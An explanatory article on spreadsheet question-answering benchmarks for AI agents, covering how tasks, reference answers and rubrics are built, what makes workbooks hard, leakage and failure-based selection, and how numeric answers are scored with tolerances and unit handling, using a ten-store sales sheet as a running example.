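# Spreadsheet question-answering benchmarks for AI agents, and how their answers are scored

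## What does a spreadsheet question-answering benchmark consist of?

A spreadsheet question-answering benchmark tests AI systems on tasks that each pair a spreadsheet with a question a colleague might ask, such as how much a region sold last year or which leases are about to change. The system opens the spreadsheet and answers, and the people running the test score its answer against one they already have. Organisations use spreadsheets to decide what to ship, what an asset is worth and whom to pay, so a wrong answer in ordinary use can be expensive.

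A spreadsheet file, or workbook, usually contains several sheets, which appear as tabs along the bottom of the screen. The system being tested may be a plain language model, which reads and writes text, but it is increasingly an agent, a language model that can run code and open files in several steps before it answers.

### The four parts of a task

Every task has a file, a question, a reference answer or rubric, and a scorer.

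The file is typically an Excel workbook or a CSV file, which is a plain-text table with commas between the values. The 70 files in *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) range from a few dozen filled cells to more than 300,000, with a median of about 3,600. The government tables in DataGovBench, introduced in *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026), average about 210,000 rows, and the largest has 11.9 million.

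Some benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, while others use requests that read like real messages. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) applies 16 question templates to spreadsheets that imitate the records of private equity funds. The questions include how many funds there are, which companies belong to the newest one, and what the median ratio of net debt to earnings is. GDP.xlsx has looser requests, such as one for the location and number of a power cabinet. The workbook for that request has about 16,000 filled cells, and the cabinet is labeled only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet. Of the 70 requests, 58 don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent has to work out where to look.

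A reference answer is the answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct. It may be a number, a name, a date, a list, or a combination of these. When acceptable replies differ too much in wording and content for one reference answer to cover them, the makers instead write a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria that the reply must meet. GDP.xlsx has about 11 criteria per task. One task is to give the form codes that record housebound patients and arthritis in a clinical dataset, and its rubric has seven criteria. Among other things, the reply must give all eight housebound codes and no others, and must mention that one of the forms has no arthritis field.

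The scorer is the rule, program or model that determines whether a reply is correct. DataGovBench counts a text answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. GDP.xlsx uses a second AI agent as the scorer, which applies the rubric and may open the file to check a claim.

### A ten-store example

The sheet below lists the sales of ten stores in thousands of dollars. It is small enough to check by eye but has several of the features that cause trouble in real workbooks. The right-hand column is commentary for the reader and is not in the file.

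| Sheet row | Store | Sales ($ thousands) | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 180 | |
| 3 | B | 160 | |
| 4 | C | 140 | |
| 5 | D | 120 | |
| 6 | E | 110 | |
| 7 | North subtotal | 710 | typed number, stores A to E |
| 8 | F | 90 | |
| 9 | G | 80 | |
| 10 | H | 60 | |
| 11 | I | 40 | a filter hides this row |
| 12 | J | 20 | |
| 13 | J | 20 | second copy of row 12 |
| 14 | South subtotal | 290 | typed number, stores F to J |

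The question is "What were total sales, and which stores sold 60 or less?" The correct answer is 1,000 (one million dollars) and stores H, I and J.

That answer depends on three decisions. The sum leaves out the subtotals because they repeat sales already in the store rows. Someone typed the subtotals in as plain numbers, so no formula shows which rows they cover. The sum includes store I's 40 because the filter only hides that row. The second J could be a further 20 of sales, but it is a copying mistake, because the South subtotal of 290 equals the total for stores F to J with J counted once. Real workbooks do not always have a subtotal to check against.

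The reference answer is the number 1,000 and the list of stores H, I and J. A rubric for the same question might have three criteria: the reply gives a total of 1,000, it names H, I and J, and it names no other store.

### Answering a question and editing a workbook

Many spreadsheet benchmarks test editing rather than question answering. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 912 tasks in which the system has to manipulate a spreadsheet. Its successor, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), has 321 tasks from finance and accounting, in which an agent fills in a financial model, repairs planted errors or draws a chart. The average task involves 11.8 sheets and 593.5 changed cells. Except for the charts, a program compares the agent's finished workbook with a reference workbook cell by cell.

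A scorer for editing tasks can therefore check much of the work. If the task on the ten-store sheet were to delete the duplicate row and write the total into a new cell, the scorer could check the deletion and the total separately. When the task is to answer a question, the result is "1,000" or some other number, which doesn't show which rows went into it. Most of the difficulties with scoring in this field come from this.

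Garre and colleagues grade only the agent's final message and ignore any file it creates, so that an agent that understands a workbook isn't marked down for formatting files badly. Other benchmarks test both skills. In *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026), agents build, edit and interpret finance workbooks. *MiMoTable* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes editing and chart-drawing among the six basic operations in its questions, but its model comparison leaves both out because most of the models could not produce a file or a chart.

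### What makes a workbook harder than a clean table

A clean table has one header row, one record in each row below it, and cells that hold what their column headings describe, but Excel doesn't enforce any of this.

The most common complication is that a workbook has several sheets. In GDP.xlsx, 52 of the 58 Excel workbooks have more than one sheet, and the largest has 60. In 41 of the 70 tasks, the agent must combine information across sheets, for instance by applying a rule on one sheet to records on another. Li and colleagues observe that the sheets in a workbook often look very similar, which makes it easy to read a cell in the right position but on the wrong sheet.

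Some rows look like records but are not. Financial spreadsheets have subtotals, section headings and dividers between funds in the middle of the data, often set apart by bold type or an underline. *SheetBrain* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in a fisheries table, where a row gives a figure and the "of which" rows under it split that figure into parts, so the numbers alone don't distinguish the whole from its parts.

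Filters can hide records the agent needs, and duplicates can cause records to be counted twice. In the GDP.xlsx task about rents, a filter hides one of the nine tenancies that belong in the answer. Eight of the 70 tasks require the agent to resolve duplicates, variant spellings, typos or malformed rows before it counts anything. In 24 tasks, the workbook has conflicting sources for the answer, and the agent must work out which one to rely on. For example, a summary total may omit a row, or a sheet's name may give the wrong year.

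Merged headers also cause problems. A person who sees "2025" centred over four quarterly columns reads it as applying to all four. But the file stores the text only in the top-left cell of the merged block, so a program that reads the cells one by one finds the other three empty.

Some of a workbook's meaning lies outside its cell values. A fill colour or strikethrough may mark a record as one to treat differently, and comments in the rent workbook record concessions to particular tenants. Such layout or formatting affects the answer in 21 GDP.xlsx tasks. Garre and colleagues checked their workbooks for 13 structural and formatting features, and the median workbook had four. Workbooks can also contain images. *From Rows to Reasoning* (Gulati, Sarguroh and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRTR-Bench, whose 30 workbooks contain 53 images, such as charts and receipts, and 23 of its 157 questions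 depend on them.

Larger workbooks are not always harder to answer questions about. Gulati and colleagues tested a system that retrieves the parts of a workbook that seem relevant and passes only those to the model. With the better models, accuracy was 86 to 93% on workbooks under 5,000 rows, 62 to 65% on those between 5,000 and 20,000, and 66 to 72% on larger ones of up to 210,000. Their explanation is that the largest workbooks are mostly repetitive transaction logs, while the mid-sized ones are consolidated accounts with many similar sections.

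Ravnik and colleagues' results similarly suggest that a shorter sheet can be harder if its layout is worse. They made variants of their files by deleting about a third of the rows and rearranging the columns. Average accuracy across models was 69.5% on one original file. It rose to 86.2% on one of that file's variants but fell to 55.2% on the other, which they think was probably because the rearrangement had removed the column naming each company's fund. Each average rests on only 21 questions, so the exact gaps are not reliable.

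### Reading the sheet as text, or exploring it with code

How the workbook reaches the model matters as much as what is in it. In FinSheet-Bench, a program reads every cell from left to right and top to bottom, separates the values with commas, and joins all the sheets into one long text. The model receives only this text and the question, and replies in one step without tools. The text leaves out colours, bold type, borders and row numbers, and keeps only the top-left value of merged cells, but it includes hidden rows. For the ten-store sheet, it would include store I with no sign that a filter had hidden it. It would also include the words "North subtotal", but a subtotal marked only in bold would look like one more store.

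Spreadsheet text also has to fit within the model's input limit. Six of the 24 FinSheet-Bench files were too long for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest model tested. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but one FRTR-Bench workbook has 49,867 rows, and some DataGovBench tables have millions.

An agent writes a few lines of code, looks at the output, and decides what to do next. The harness, the software that supplies the tools, limits and instructions during a test, determines what the agent can try. In GDP.xlsx the agent has a command line, a file editor, Python and the spreadsheet program LibreOffice, and it may take up to 200 turns and 60 minutes. It can list every sheet, comment, filter and image in the workbook, but if it doesn't, it may miss information, because the usual way to load a sheet in Python, as a data frame, keeps the values and drops the formats, comments and drawings. Wang and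 colleagues also note that agents often print only the first few rows, and so misjudge a sheet that has its real header further down or holds more than one table.

Two comparisons bear on whether models do better with a spreadsheet given as text or by writing code to read it, and neither shows a clear winner. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o both ways and got 69.0% with text and 69.2% with code. Code did better on simple tables (81.7% to 73.8%) but worse on the hardest ones (50.8% to 62.1%), where the model often could not write code that located the right data. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on SheetBench, a set of 69 difficult tasks. Given the sheets as text, it solved 16 of the 21 tasks on complex layouts but only one of the 20 on large sheets. Their own agent, built on the same model, first writes an overview of the workbook, then runs code, then checks its result. It solved 20 of the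 complex-layout tasks and 11 of the large-sheet tasks. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date. The reasons for the differences are less dated, since code helps with large sheets and seeing the whole layout helps with complex structure.

A model's score for reading flattened text does not apply to working with Excel files, or vice versa. Ravnik and colleagues state that their results cover only models reading flattened text.

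### From Wikipedia tables to whole workbooks

The first of these benchmarks was WikiTableQuestions, which Pasupat and Liang (2015) introduced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. It has 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Pasupat and Liang removed everything that was not text from the tables, split merged cells and copied the content into each piece. Their own system answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. For years the standard task remained roughly the same, a free-form question about a single table. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the later additions of multiple tables and hierarchical headers. *TableBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the questions harder but not the tables. Its 886 questions fall into 18 categories and take several steps of reasoning, while its tables are deliberately of moderate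 complexity, averaging about 17 rows and 7 columns. MiMoTable, at the end of 2024, moved to actual spreadsheet files. It has 1,719 questions about 428 files, some with several sheets, several tables to a sheet or multi-level headers. In 2026 the benchmarks expanded to whole workbooks and very large datasets. FRTR-Bench appeared in January with 3.9 million cells in 30 workbooks, followed by FinSheet-Bench in March, DataGovBench in July and GDP.xlsx on 30 September. On GDP.xlsx, the best of the 20 model configurations tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts.

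## Where do the questions and reference answers come from?

A benchmark needs questions that people might plausibly ask and defensible answers. The three main ways to get both are to fill in question templates and compute the answers with a program, to have language models draft questions for people to check, and to ask professionals to write tasks from their own work. FinSheet-Bench, DataGovBench and GDP.xlsx each use one of these methods.

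### Templates with computed answers

Ravnik and colleagues wanted to test models on the spreadsheets in which private equity managers report their investments. Investors sign non-disclosure agreements to see these files, so nobody can publish them. The team therefore kept the layouts of eight real files and replaced the contents.

The team replaced the data row by row, each row describing one company that a fund had invested in. They gave each new row an invented company and new dates, but kept the original's status (sold or still held) because it determines which cells are blank. To disguise the amounts, they drew two scaling factors, A and B, between 0.5 and 2.0, and a separate factor k, between 0.95 and 1.05, for every value. They multiplied purchase figures by A and k, sale figures by B and k, and ratios of sale to purchase by B/A and k.

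Suppose a fund bought a company at a value of 100 and sold it at 250, a multiple of 2.5. With A = 1.2 and B = 0.8, the invented company costs 120 and sells for 200. The multiple becomes 2.5 × 0.8/1.2, or about 1.67, which still equals 200/120. But each of the three figures also has its own k, so in the worst case the multiple in the sheet would differ by about 16% from the one a model would calculate from the two amounts. This mismatch arises only where the original figures didn't follow an exact formula, because where they did, the team applied the same formula to the new ones. The team also notes that real files contain small inconsistencies.

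After adding more rows, the team had eight files with 34 to 152 companies each. Two variants of each file brought the total to 24. The variants contain the kinds of changes people make to real spreadsheets. One has a fund's name misspelled as "Fdund II" in the only place it appears, and several have rows with averages or medians under each fund.

Thirteen of the 16 question templates produce one question per file. The other three take the name of a company or fund, and the team drew three names for each, which gives up to 22 questions per file and about 500 in all. To get the reference answers, they copied the relevant fields of each spreadsheet by hand into a clean table and ran fixed Python functions on it. On the ten-store sheet, the person making the clean table would drop the subtotals and the second store J. Every answer, whether a total, a median or the name of the best-selling store,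 would depend on those decisions. The arithmetic is very reliable, but one copying mistake could make several answers wrong.

### Model drafts with human checks

To build their benchmark, Hasegawa and colleagues downloaded all the datasets on 53 English-language open-data sites, most of them run by governments. They kept only those with a readable CSV file of more than 5,000 rows, a written description and a licence that allows redistribution. The finished benchmark uses 178 datasets, 125 of them from the national portals of Canada and the United States and the state portal of California.

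Four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, then wrote questions about each dataset. The largest tables have millions of rows and don't fit into a model's input, so a program summarised each column. It gave the lowest and highest values for numbers, the first and last dates for dates, and the full list or a sample of 20 for categories. A model can't detect duplicate records from these summaries alone, so it would write a question about them only by chance.

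For each dataset, the same four models each picked their five favourite questions and gave them 5 points down to 1. The ten questions with the most points were kept, leaving 1,840 candidates across all datasets. Each model then wrote Python code to answer each candidate, and the team ran the code. The team discarded 114 candidates (6.2%) as too simple because all four answers were the same.

People with experience in data analysis went through the remaining 1,726 and rejected most of them:

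| Reason for rejection | Candidates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs knowledge the dataset doesn't supply | 550 | No file explains what a column's codes mean |
| The question is ambiguous | 354 | It asks for "the year" when the table has calendar and fiscal years |
| The answer would be of no use | 611 | An average latitude and longitude that falls in the ocean |

The annotators revised the wording, corrected the code and checked the answer for each of the 211 question sets that remained. The team also paraphrased column names in the questions so that a model couldn't simply match words. A second group of annotators, who hadn't worked on the revisions, then marked each item as good, ambiguous or wrong. Of these sets, 116 contain several linked questions, for a total of 414 individual questions across all the sets.

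Removing questions that all four models answer identically can discard questions they all get wrong. On the ten-store sheet, four models that each add up the whole sales column would all get 2,020, and the question would be removed as too easy even though every model had double-counted. If two models answered 1,000, one 1,020 and one 2,020, the question would stay and a person would decide the correct answer. The filter removed few questions here, so the loss is small at most, but a benchmark with a stricter filter of this kind could lose more.

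### Tasks written by professionals

For GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI recruited professionals from 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and law. Each professional chose a task from their own work that leading AI models had failed at, and wrote the request as they would put it to a colleague. They then prepared the file, either from public data or by imitating the files they work with. Reviewers checked the file, the request, the professional's expected reasoning and the criteria in three rounds. The benchmark has 70 requests about 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files, with 791 criteria.

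The authors know how the work goes wrong, so they could build the likely mistakes into the rubric. Of the criteria, 140 forbid a particular error, such as counting a lease break whose notice deadline has passed. In 14 tasks, the request contains a wrong figure or asks for something that can't be worked out from the file, and a good reply has to point this out. The DataGovBench annotators threw out questions that couldn't be answered from the data, and the FinSheet-Bench team asked a question only where a file had the columns for it.

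*AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also uses tasks from people's daily work, but doesn't require that a model had failed at them. Contributors in areas such as finance, sales and human resources supplied the tasks, and the team removed personal and commercially sensitive details. Of the 603 tasks, 37.5% (about 226) are question answering, and the rest ask for charts or files. Experts labelled each answer independently, and at least two others reviewed it. This usually took one to two hours per task. About 27% of the full set require the agent to combine several files, up to 14 in one case.

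*SpreadsheetBench 2*, whose tasks also come from experts, has reviewers solve each task themselves. They compare their result with the reference workbook and revise the task with its writers until the solutions match. A senior expert settles any remaining disagreement. Solving the task is probably a better check than reading the answer, because a reviewer who starts from the request alone is more likely to notice that the answer relies on an unstated assumption than one who has already read the writer's reasoning.

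Experts can also work with invented data. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had 42 accounting experts help create ten fictional companies, each shown as it stood at the end of a month, and write 160 tasks about them. Before producing the files, the team listed every contradiction it meant to plant. It therefore knows where the contradictions are, whereas someone using a real file may miss one.

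### Realism, certainty and cost

FinSheet-Bench has realistic layouts, but its questions are less realistic. A finance specialist on the team helped design them, and an investor might well ask any of them, but each is self-contained and specifies the information required. DataGovBench uses real data at full size, but nobody had needed to ask its questions. A third of the candidate questions, 611 in all, were useless, which suggests that the 2024-era models that drafted them were poor at identifying useful questions. The requests in GDP.xlsx and AIDABench come from people who needed the answer. But the GDP.xlsx contributors prepared their files for the test, so some may be tidier, or contain more traps, than the files on their own computers.

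The more judgement a question needs, the less certain its reference answer tends to be. A program can compute a median with certainty, but when a GDP.xlsx workbook has conflicting sources, the reference answer depends on which one an expert trusts. Computed answers don't guarantee good questions either. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions that require an agent to identify something, look up its properties and calculate with them. It computes every answer with code, yet human evaluators judged only 76% of the questions valid. Checking the wording of thousands of generated questions is much harder than checking questions made from 16 fixed templates, which people can do in an afternoon.

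With templates, most of the work goes into the files, so a seventeenth template would need only one more function to answer it on all 24. Drafting questions with a language model takes little compute (9,246 model calls for the whole DataGovBench pipeline), but people had to review about eight candidates for each one they kept. Expert tasks take the most work per question. At one to two hours each, the AIDABench answers alone would have taken roughly 600 to 1,200 hours. This is one reason such sets tend to be small. GDP.xlsx has only 70 tasks, so a score on it can shift by several points depending on which tasks happened to be chosen.

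### Leakage and held-out tasks

Leakage happens when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the data developers use to train models. A model may then remember an answer without reading the workbook, and its score will be too high.

The methods differ in how well they guard against models having trained on the test material. Ravnik and colleagues could rerun their procedure with new scaling factors, so a model that repeated memorised totals would be wrong, though it might still remember how many funds each layout has. The tables in DataGovBench were public before the benchmark existed, so models may have trained on them, though not on the questions. Yang and colleagues published AIDABench openly, so anyone can inspect the reference answers or train on them.

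Garre and colleagues instead published only three of their 70 tasks. They hold out the other 67, keeping them private and running the tests themselves. The public tasks carry a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the tasks in their training data and remove them. During a test, the agent's computer can connect only to the service that runs the model, so the agent can't search the web. Benchek and colleagues also keep their 160 tasks private, release ten others as examples, and screen their invented documents against public sources.

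Outsiders can't check the 67 private reference answers for the held-out tasks, so they have to trust the three rounds of review. The tasks aren't completely secret, because each test sends the request and whatever the agent reads from the workbook to the company that hosts the model. The company's terms of service determine whether it may keep the text or train on it.

### How choosing hard questions lowers scores

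Benchmark makers want questions that distinguish between good models, so they often look for ones that models get wrong. If a model fails 10 of 100 requests from an office, it scores zero on a benchmark made up of those 10, although it handled the other 90. A newer model that solves four of the 10, along with everything the old one solved, would score 40% on the benchmark and 94% on all 100 requests.

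*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, shows how much removing easy questions can lower scores. It started with 2,200 generated questions and kept the 1,013 that at most two of four models answered correctly. The four models averaged about 36% on the kept questions. Their average on all 2,200 must have been between 57% and 71%, because at least three of them answered each discarded question correctly. *ARCH-B* then reviewed the hard questions by hand, because a question that every model misses may be ambiguous or invalid.

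Keeping only the questions a model fails therefore raises the share of faulty ones. If 2% of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model gets 80% of the sound questions right but is marked wrong on all the faulty ones, about 9% of the questions it fails will be faulty.

Questions that one model fails are usually harder for other models too. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on describing time series, tested this by giving five other models two sets of questions, one that the model Qwen 2.5 Omni had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong.

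| Model | Questions Qwen got right | Questions Qwen got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 72% | 43% |
| Idefics 2 | 65% | 46% |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2 | 54% | 49% |
| SmolVLM | 53% | 48% |

All five models did worse on the second set, by 5 to 29 points, so the filter affected some far more than others. InternVL 2.5 fell from first place to last, and Llama-3.2 and SmolVLM, the two weakest models on the first set, did best on the second. The makers released both the full set of 38,400 questions and the hard subset of 7,000, so readers can see how the selection affected the results.

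Keeping only the questions that a model fails can also be unfair to that model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, kept only questions that five models with publicly available weights had all failed. It was meant to evaluate commercial models, and filtering with one of them would have put that one at a disadvantage. Using other models makes the comparison between the commercial models fairer, but it still lowers all their scores.

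Leaving out the 114 unanimous candidates probably had a modest effect on DataGovBench scores. The annotators kept about 12% of the candidates they read. If they had kept the same share of the unanimous ones, the benchmark would have about 14 more question sets. Even if the leading system had solved all 14, its score would have risen only from 39% to about 43%.

The effect of selection is harder to measure in GDP.xlsx, because every task author began with a model failure and there is no unselected set for comparison. Its pass rates are therefore for work already known to give models trouble. Yang and colleagues didn't select for failure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, answered 68.6% of their question-answering tasks correctly on the first try. The much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1% of attempts on GDP.xlsx. The choice of tasks can't explain all of that difference, because GDP.xlsx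 also has stricter scoring, which requires a reply to meet every criterion in its rubric.

Agents can score much higher on ordinary office tasks. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, on which the best agents scored 98%. One of them was Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 30.3% of attempts on GDP.xlsx. The tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty, so neither figure shows how often the model succeeds at spreadsheet work in general. Artificial Analysis looked for fair ways to make its tasks harder, found none that separated the top models, and published its findings instead of a benchmark. Easy tests tend not to become benchmarks for this reason, so public leaderboards lean towards tasks that models still fail.

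## When does a numeric answer count as correct?

The same number can be written in many ways, and a scoring program has to handle them. The total for the ten-store sheet is 1,000, in thousands of dollars, but an agent might write "1000", "$1.0 million", or three sentences of working that end in the total. The program has to find the number in the reply, remove any symbols, determine the unit, and decide how far the number may be from the reference answer. Any of these steps can lead it to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

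### Finding the number in the reply

The scorer that Ravnik and colleagues wrote for FinSheet-Bench makes two programmatic attempts to match the answer. It first looks for a number that stands clearly apart from the surrounding text. If that gives no confident match, it considers any number in the reply.

The wider search finds correct answers in unusually worded replies, but it makes a false pass (a wrong answer marked correct) more likely. Suppose an agent adds up the whole sales column, including its two subtotals, and writes, "Total sales were 2,020, of which 1,000 is in the subtotal rows." The true total is 1,000, the sum of the two subtotals, so a scorer that accepts a match with any number in the reply would pass this wrong answer.

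Requiring all the numbers to match causes false failures instead. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Pall's scorer accepts a reply if its text is close enough to the reference. Otherwise, it extracts the numbers from both and passes the reply only if the two sets are identical. Pall had instructed the models to show their calculation steps, so a correct reply could fail because its working contained extra numbers.

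To check the reference answers, a second person answered 44 of the numerical questions without seeing the references. The scorer marked 8 of those answers (18%) as disagreeing. Pall went through all eight and found that each gave the same result as the reference, differing only in things like extra steps, the currency symbol, the unit label or the date format.

The text comparison can also pass wrong amounts. Its similarity threshold of 0.72 is reasonable for sentences, but "Rs. 5,600 crore" (a crore is ten million) would pass as a match for "Rs. 5,500 crore" because their similarity is about 0.92.

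Years also complicate scoring, because replies about annual figures often contain them. OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions from the data company Databricks, uses US Treasury bulletins rather than spreadsheets, but nearly all its answers are numbers, most of them taken or calculated from large tables. According to *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), a paper about self-improving agents, the OfficeQA scorer ignores whole numbers from 1900 to 2100 unless the reference answer is itself a year. This prevents the "1940" in a sentence about spending in 1940 from matching an amount of similar size. However, a scorer that follows this rule would also ignore a reply of 1,950 when the reference is 1,950.4, even if its tolerance would have allowed the difference.

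Some benchmarks fix where the answer goes so that the scorer doesn't have to search for it. Some OfficeQA questions ask for the results inside square brackets, and *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, has them return a number in a named field. This makes extraction reliable, but an agent that finds the right number may still fail if it ignores the format. FinSheet-Bench lets models answer freely. Its two program stages settled only about 45% of the numeric answers, and language models judged about half.

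### Symbols, units and percentages

Differences in commas, currency signs and trailing zeros are relatively easy to handle. The grading rules in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, treat 22245 and 22245.00 as the same number and ignore currency symbols. However, removing commas is safe only for replies that use English number formatting. In French or German, "1,5" means one and a half, and deleting the comma turns it into 15. Numbers written as words also need converting. Pall found replies that gave "50%" where the reference answer was "fifty per cent".

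Unit mistakes are much larger, usually putting the answer off by a factor of a thousand or a million. If the reference is 1,000, in thousands of dollars, a scorer that ignores the word "million" reads "$1.0 million" as 1.0 and marks it wrong. It also accepts "$1,000", which is a thousand times too small. A scorer can avoid both errors by converting unit words into full amounts, as OfficeQA's does, if the reference is recorded with its unit. Then "1,000 thousand" and "$1.0 million" both become 1,000,000. A model judge can also do the conversion, but it may make unit mistakes too.

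If a sheet lists dollar amounts in thousands, an answer of "1000" is ambiguous unless the question specifies the unit. The agent may mean a thousand dollars, or it may be copying the figure from the sheet, which would mean a million. One OfficeQA question asks for total defence spending "in millions of nominal dollars", so a number without a unit has only one meaning.

Percentages cause a similar problem, especially in spreadsheets. Excel stores 5% as 0.05 and adds the percent sign through the cell's format, so a person sees 5% while an agent that loads the file in Python gets 0.05. The LongDS-Bench rules ignore percent signs, so "5%" matches "5", but that alone doesn't determine whether 0.05 also matches. If it doesn't, a reply of 0.05 against a reference of 5 is 99% too low.

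A scorer could accept either the number or 100 times the number, but then it would also pass real hundredfold errors, such as 0.05% for 5%. If it converts only replies that have a percent sign, it handles "5%" and "0.05" correctly, but a bare "5" is still unclear. As with units, it is better to specify the expected form in the question.

### Measuring the distance from the reference

Most scorers that accept a near miss use relative tolerance, which limits the error as a share of the reference value. An answer is correct if

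|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ τ

where τ (tau) is the tolerance. For the ten-store sheet, an answer of 1,020 has an error of 20/1,000, or 2%. It fails with a tolerance of 1% and passes with 5%.

The formula divides by the reference answer, so it fails when that answer is zero, as when an account balances or a value doesn't change. Requiring exactly zero in these cases can reject correct calculations, because computers store most decimals only approximately. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 0.00000000000000006 instead of 0.

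The usual solution is to add an absolute tolerance, a fixed amount by which the answer may differ:

|answer − reference| ≤ max(ε, τ × |reference|)

Here ε (epsilon) is the fixed amount, and the larger of the two allowances applies. The fixed amount has to suit the data. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* scores SpreadsheetBench 2 workbooks with an allowed relative error of 1% in numeric cells, or an absolute error of 0.01 if either the agent's value or the correct value is zero. An allowance of 0.01 is fine for dollars, but a growth rate of 0.8% is stored as 0.008, so an agent that wrote 0 in that cell would pass.

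Reference answers close to zero are also awkward to score, particularly when they are the difference between two large numbers. Suppose revenue is 1,000 and costs are 990, so profit is 10. An agent that reads revenue as 1,001 gets revenue wrong by 0.1% but profit wrong by 10%.

A relative tolerance is stricter for small counts than for large ones. With a 5% tolerance, an answer that is off by one fails if the true count is 19 but passes if it is 21. FinSheet-Bench asks how many companies each fund holds, and its published rules make no exception for counts, so answers that are off by one may pass for some of its larger funds. SpatialBench sets absolute tolerances for counts. One of its questions has a reference answer of 1,374,915 cells and accepts errors of up to 50, to allow for small differences in how people order their filtering steps. A 5% tolerance would accept errors of nearly 69,000.

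A percentage tolerance is especially loose for years. If the correct answer is 2010, a 5% tolerance accepts every year from 1910 to 2110. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about charts, requires an exact match for years so that 2009 isn't accepted for 2010.

A relative error only makes sense on a scale where zero means "none". Year zero is an arbitrary starting point, and so is zero degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the reference is 20°C, an answer of 21.5°C is 7.5% off and fails a 5% tolerance. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 70.7, which is 4% off, so the answer passes. Invoice numbers and product codes aren't quantities, so a scorer should compare them as text.

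### Where the 5% tolerance comes from

Benchmarks about charts commonly accept a numeric answer within 5% of the correct value. *ChartAgent* (2025), a system for answering questions about charts, adopted this tolerance because PlotQA (2020), ChartQA (2022) and many later benchmarks used it. It suits charts because people can't estimate the height of a bar exactly, but that reason doesn't apply to spreadsheets, where the value is in the cell.

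Ravnik and colleagues give a different reason for using a tolerance in FinSheet-Bench. Their reference values have one or two decimals, and models often give the same figure at another precision, such as "12.3" for "12.34". The first stage of their scorer allows an error of 2.5%, and the second allows just under 5%. An answer that is 3.5% off fails the first stage but passes the second, so the tolerance is just under 5% in practice.

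Rounding explains only a small part of that allowance, since 12.3 and 12.34 differ by 0.3%. Rounding to one decimal changes a number by at most 0.05, which is 5% of 1.0 but only 0.005% of 1,000. A 5% tolerance is therefore about right for a ratio near 1 and far too wide for a large total. It can also be too narrow for small numbers, since rounding 0.36 to 0.4 changes it by 11%. Ravnik and colleagues themselves warn that a 5% error in a valuation could misrepresent millions.

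Rounding the reply to the same number of decimals as the reference would work better than a 5% tolerance. If the reference is 12.3, the scorer rounds the reply to one decimal before comparing, so 12.34 passes and 12.8 fails. A 5% tolerance accepts both. The scorer also needs a rule for replies with fewer decimals than the reference. For example, LongDS-Bench marks 0.12 wrong when the reference is 0.125.

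Excel and Python round some numbers differently when they lie exactly halfway between two possible results. Excel's ROUND function turns 0.125 into 0.13, while Python's gives 0.12. A reference answer computed in one and an agent's answer computed in the other can therefore differ in the last digit even though both are correct. A scorer that otherwise requires an exact match should allow a difference of one in the last decimal place unless the question states the rounding method.

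### The cases for zero tolerance and for 5%

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which contains the 133 hardest OfficeQA questions, uses a tolerance of zero for its main results. If the reference answer is 543 million, 543.1 million counts as wrong. Databricks says in *Introducing OfficeQA* that its customers need this precision, and that a revenue forecast that is 5% off can lead to very bad decisions.

The strongest evidence for a strict rule comes from a test in which models answered the OfficeQA Pro questions without seeing any documents. Each model got less than 3% right with zero tolerance, but 17% to 24% right with a 5% tolerance. They had learned enough about US public finances in training to make good estimates, and many of these were close enough to count as correct under the looser rule. The effect should be smaller for private or invented workbooks, because models are less likely to have learned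 their contents, but it is a serious objection to a wide tolerance for benchmarks built on public data.

Even a very small tolerance can accept an answer taken from the wrong source. In one case Databricks describes, an agent added up five years of federal debt figures from the June 2010 bulletin, when the correct, revised figures were in the September issue. The result was off by $21 million, or 0.01% of the total, so a tolerance of 0.1% would have accepted it.

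*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) has a better reason for using 5%. It plants statistical patterns in public tables and asks agents to find them. In one type of question, a column has its greatest effect at some middle value, and the agent has to name the column and the value. The reference value is an estimate, made by fitting two smooth curves to the data and averaging the positions of their peaks. An agent that fits a slightly different curve will get a slightly different but equally correct value. The benchmark is stricter with answers that aren't estimates, such as column names, which have to be right.

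### The ten-store total under four rules

Suppose four agents answer the question about total sales with "1,000 thousand", "$1.0 million", "1000" and "about 1,020". The table shows how four rules would score these answers. The reference answer is 1,000 for the rules that ignore units and $1 million for the rules that convert them.

| Reply | Same text, ignoring commas and "$" | Number only, within 5% | Units converted, exact | Units converted, within 5% |
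|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,000 thousand" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "$1.0 million" | Fail | Fail (reads 1.0) | Pass | Pass |
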